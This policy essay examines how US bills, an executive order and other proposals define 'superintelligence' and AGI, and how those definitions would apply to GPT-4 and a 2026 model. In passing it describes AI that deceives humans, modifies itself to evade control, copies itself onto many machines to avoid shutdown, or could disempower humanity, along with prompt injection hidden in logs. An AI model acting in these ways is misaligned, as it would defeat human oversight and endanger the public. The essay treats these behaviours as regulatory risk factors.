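On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both bills went to committee and have little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, but they are still the best test of whether lawmakers can make "superintelligence" a legal category.

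*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two ways for a system to qualify as superintelligence. The first is that its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

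The summary of the superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders uses the word "match," which would extend the ban to AGI under the ordinary meanings of the two terms. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses those meanings.

The sponsors used different words in their 23 September release, where superintelligence "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, also used "exceeds" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the House bill as covering AI that "surpasses" people across most fields. The accounts from the day of introduction onwards agree, so "exceeds" is probably closer to the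 bill as introduced.

Suppose officials divide human thought into 100 fields, and a model is better than people in 20 of them, equal in 70 and worse in 10. The wording in the summary would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people in 90 fields, but the wording in the release would allow it because it exceeds them in only 20.

Something like this could apply to a product already on sale. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, the summary's wording might make Astra illegal, while the wording in the release might not. (Brockman also has a commercial reason to describe the model that way.)

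The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley, has a narrower definition. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a superintelligence must exhibit "all of the characteristics" on a list, or be easy to modify so that it does. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes them as working autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding people across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control. (Another unofficial summary, from Congress Docket, calls the required performance "superhuman", so the difference between matching and exceeding gets lost here too.)

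Hawley's definition requires a system both to outperform everyone and to be able to modify itself, whereas Sanders and Casar's requires only one of the two. A system that outperformed everyone but couldn't modify itself would therefore meet their definition but not his. Hawley's bill would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, while theirs would impose prison terms of up to 20 years. It would make more sense to use the broader definition for the evaluation programme and the narrower one for the crime.

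A company could also break a ban on development without knowing it, because companies often discover what a model can do only after training it. The Standard reports that individuals face prison only for reckless violations of certain provisions, which should protect an engineer who had no reason to expect the result. The employer might still lose the model, since the planned Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

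The sponsors partly deal with the timing through a separate list of warning signs. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying their own functions. Schuett would probably prefer this part because it lists sources of risk. But the bill would need a stricter test for "deceiving humans", which is broad enough to cover a customer-service bot that introduces itself with a human name.

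### The pause on advanced AI

The bill would separately pause the development of "advanced" AI until the new department had its staff and safety rules. Lawmakers chose to define these systems by the amount of computation used to train them. The Standard reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of the department would adjust the figure every year.

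The bill combines two very different definitions. A company could calculate whether the pause applied to it, but would need lawyers and psychologists to work out whether the ban did, and might still be unsure. The pause would also cover far more systems, including models like GPT-4, which is more than three years old and which few people would now call advanced.

The pause could affect infrastructure operators that don't build any AI. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train a finished model a little more on new material) a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that hadn't been released. A water utility could apparently keep using the general-purpose agent it had already installed, but it couldn't fine-tune the agent on its own maintenance logs. Unless the bill makes an exception, a vendor might also be unable to retrain the agent to ignore malicious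 instructions hidden in a log, which would work against the law's safety purpose.

Hawley's bill and California's SB 53 set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 falls below that. Both figures roughly reflect how many companies the lawmakers wanted to include, rather than a point at which AI becomes dangerous.

### Defining AI by the harm it could cause

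Some proposals would define a ban by the outcomes people fear, rather than by performance or computation. They would ban AI that could cause human extinction or take control from humanity. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, objects that such a rule can't work if it takes effect only after the outcome has happened, since nobody would be left to enforce a law against extinction. The essay recommends defining the abilities and other risk factors that lead to the disaster, as other laws on dangerous technology do.

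Sanders and Casar avoid the worst version of this mistake, because their ban covers a system that *could* disempower humanity, whether or not it has tried. Proving that a system has this ability would still be very hard. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it can overthrow a government. A prosecutor would have to argue from smaller tests, and the company's experts would reply that finding a flaw in a web browser is very different from being able to disempower humanity.

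Casar also gives a simpler definition in an interview excerpt in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, where he describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Whether a system meets this definition depends as much on the precautions people take as on the AI itself. A fairly unintelligent program could be impossible to turn off if it had copied itself onto millions of badly secured machines, while a far more intelligent one would be easy to turn off if it ran in a locked room with a single plug.

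The threshold of disempowering humanity is also too high for a power or water company, as it was in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. An AI that could cause a month-long national blackout might not count under this part of the ban unless a court decided that the blackout undermined the US government.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no duties on private companies.

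The order defines "Super Intelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this covers any machine-based system that works towards goals set by people and whose forecasts, advice or choices affect a physical or virtual environment. A program that predicts tomorrow's water demand to help a utility schedule its pumps easily fits this definition, so in a federal report it is now "Super Intelligence".

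The White House chose the term "super intelligence" for the message it sends. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House argues in a fact sheet that the term "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". The term would be useless as a risk category because it covers everything previously called AI.

It could still cause trouble in a risk register. Suppose a federal agency warns utilities about "Super Intelligence" in control rooms, and a manager files the warning under a register entry for superintelligence. The entry would then fill up with problems like faulty sensors and bad forecasts, which people who want a separate entry are trying to keep out of it. This may happen soon, because Trump has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to consult infrastructure providers and report within 120 days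 of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Utilities that take part would be wise to ask which systems each of its questions is about.

The order may eventually produce a real definition, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the instructions, under which the adviser is to address whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing one. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the White House has to publish the proposal, and no public version seems to have appeared.

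Only Congress could put the change into law. If Congress narrowed the present meaning to the most capable systems, laws that now apply to a utility's forecasting software might stop applying to it. If Congress kept the present meaning under a new name, a later law on superintelligence in the ordinary sense would need another term.

### Applying the definitions to two models

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are useful test cases because they are three and a half years apart. The conclusions below are inferences from published evidence, and no court or regulator has made them.

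| Definition | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Competent" AGI in *Levels of AGI* | Not covered. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" | Undecidable. There is no agreed list of tasks |
| AGI in *A Definition of AGI* | Not covered. It scored 27% | Undecidable until someone runs the test. GPT-5 scored just under 60% |
| Aguirre's AGI | Not covered. It was general, but it mostly answered questions | Undecidable. It attacked AISI's hardened network for many hours without help, but "high" autonomy has no agreed level |
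| Ban bill, "match or exceed" across a broad range | Undecidable. OpenAI reported that it beat most human candidates in many exams, but exams aren't all of cognition | Undecidable, leaning towards covered. OpenAI's president said it could qualify as AGI |
| Ban bill, "exceeds" across most domains | Not covered. It was well below an educated adult in several abilities | Undecidable. Nobody has listed the domains |
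| Ban bill, able to disempower humanity | Not covered. Testers found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources | Undecidable. It is very good at cyberattack, but no test covers the rest |
| At least 10²⁵ training operations | Covered, by Epoch AI's estimate | Very probably covered. OpenAI could settle it from its records |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Not covered, by the same estimate | Undecidable from outside. OpenAI could settle it from its records |
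| "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434 | Covered | Covered |

Most of the definitions give a clear answer for GPT-4, which nobody needs to ban, but every definition based on ability gives an uncertain answer for Astra, the model a regulator would care about in late 2026. People wrote the definitions to describe something beyond the systems of their day, so classifying a system was easy until systems got close to what the definitions described.

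Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. Someone could run the test in *A Definition of AGI* on Astra, and OpenAI could publish one number about its training. But no experiment could settle whether a model that is better than people at programming and worse at remembering what happened last week "exceeds" humans across most domains until officials decide what those words mean.

### Wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions

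Even with an agreed test, a regulator would make mistakes, and rare dangers make false alarms more common than people expect. As an invented example, say that a regulator tests 200 models, of which two are truly dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

Dangerous models flagged: 2 × 90% = 1.8

Safe models flagged: 198 × 5% = 9.9

On average, the test would flag about 12 models, and about 10 of them would be safe. The regulator could reduce the false alarms with a stricter test, but would then miss more dangerous models.

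The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the label leads to. If a regulator labels twelve models and only two are dangerous, the ten mistakes are acceptable when the label leads to another week of testing, but not when it leads to prison or the destruction of the model. A single term such as "superintelligence" therefore can't be used both to select models for testing and to justify drastic action. A regulator could instead choose which models to examine using a broad, easily applied definition, such as the EU's rebuttable presumption at 10²⁵ operations, and require much stronger evidence before doing anything drastic.

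For infrastructure, the most worrying system to wrongly exclude is a narrow hacking system that could shut down a water plant despite using little computation and scoring badly on every test of general intelligence. The system most likely to be wrongly included is a large general-purpose model that a utility uses to summarise repair manuals. Both errors arise because definitions of AGI measure the breadth of a system's abilities.

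### Models change after the test

A model can change after a regulator tests it, because developers retrain models and customers fine-tune them or connect them to new tools. Both US bills try to deal with this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. But a change that is easy for a leading laboratory might be very hard for a water company. A definition could set a limit for "easily", such as less than $100,000 and a month's work by a small team with public tools. A developer could then hire such a team to test whether its system can be modified within that limit.

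Tests based on computation can also include later training. SB 53 counts the operations used for later fine-tuning toward its 10²⁶ threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the change used more than a third of the original computation. A utility that fine-tuned an agent on its repair records would use a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't take on a provider's duties.

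That is sensible for the utility, but measuring computation can miss changes that increase risk. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model also takes very little computation, and it could turn a model that refuses to attack a power grid into one that tries. Connecting a model to a plant's controls takes no training.

### Who would do the testing

The developer is the easiest choice. It has the model, the training records and the staff, and only it can report the computation exactly. But it also has an interest in the answer, as OpenAI's grading of its own models showed. The current US approach still relies mostly on developers. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the executive order, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary,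 according to Crowell & Moring, and an auditor who checks whether controls work may not be the right person to decide whether a model is an AGI.

An operator would struggle to classify a model. A water utility usually rents access through a vendor and sees only the model's answers, so it can't count the training operations, and it has no reason to employ people who could run hundreds of cognitive tests. But the ban could apply to operators too. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would prohibit acquiring a superintelligence as well as developing one. A utility could buy a banned model as part of a maintenance package, so it would want a federal list to check, or at least a written guarantee from the vendor.

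Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would send the new department their plans before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet. These powers would let the government check a developer's claims, whereas it now depends on developers' cooperation. An executive order from June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and The Standard reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

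Expertise could be harder to get than legal powers. Even AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, needed five months to prepare a single test network. A new department would need many such tests, in fields from virology to electrical engineering, and would have to replace them as models improved. It could do this for a short list of dangerous abilities, but testing "nearly all cognitive tasks" would take a far larger organisation. The developer would probably release another model before that organisation's staff agreed on a result.
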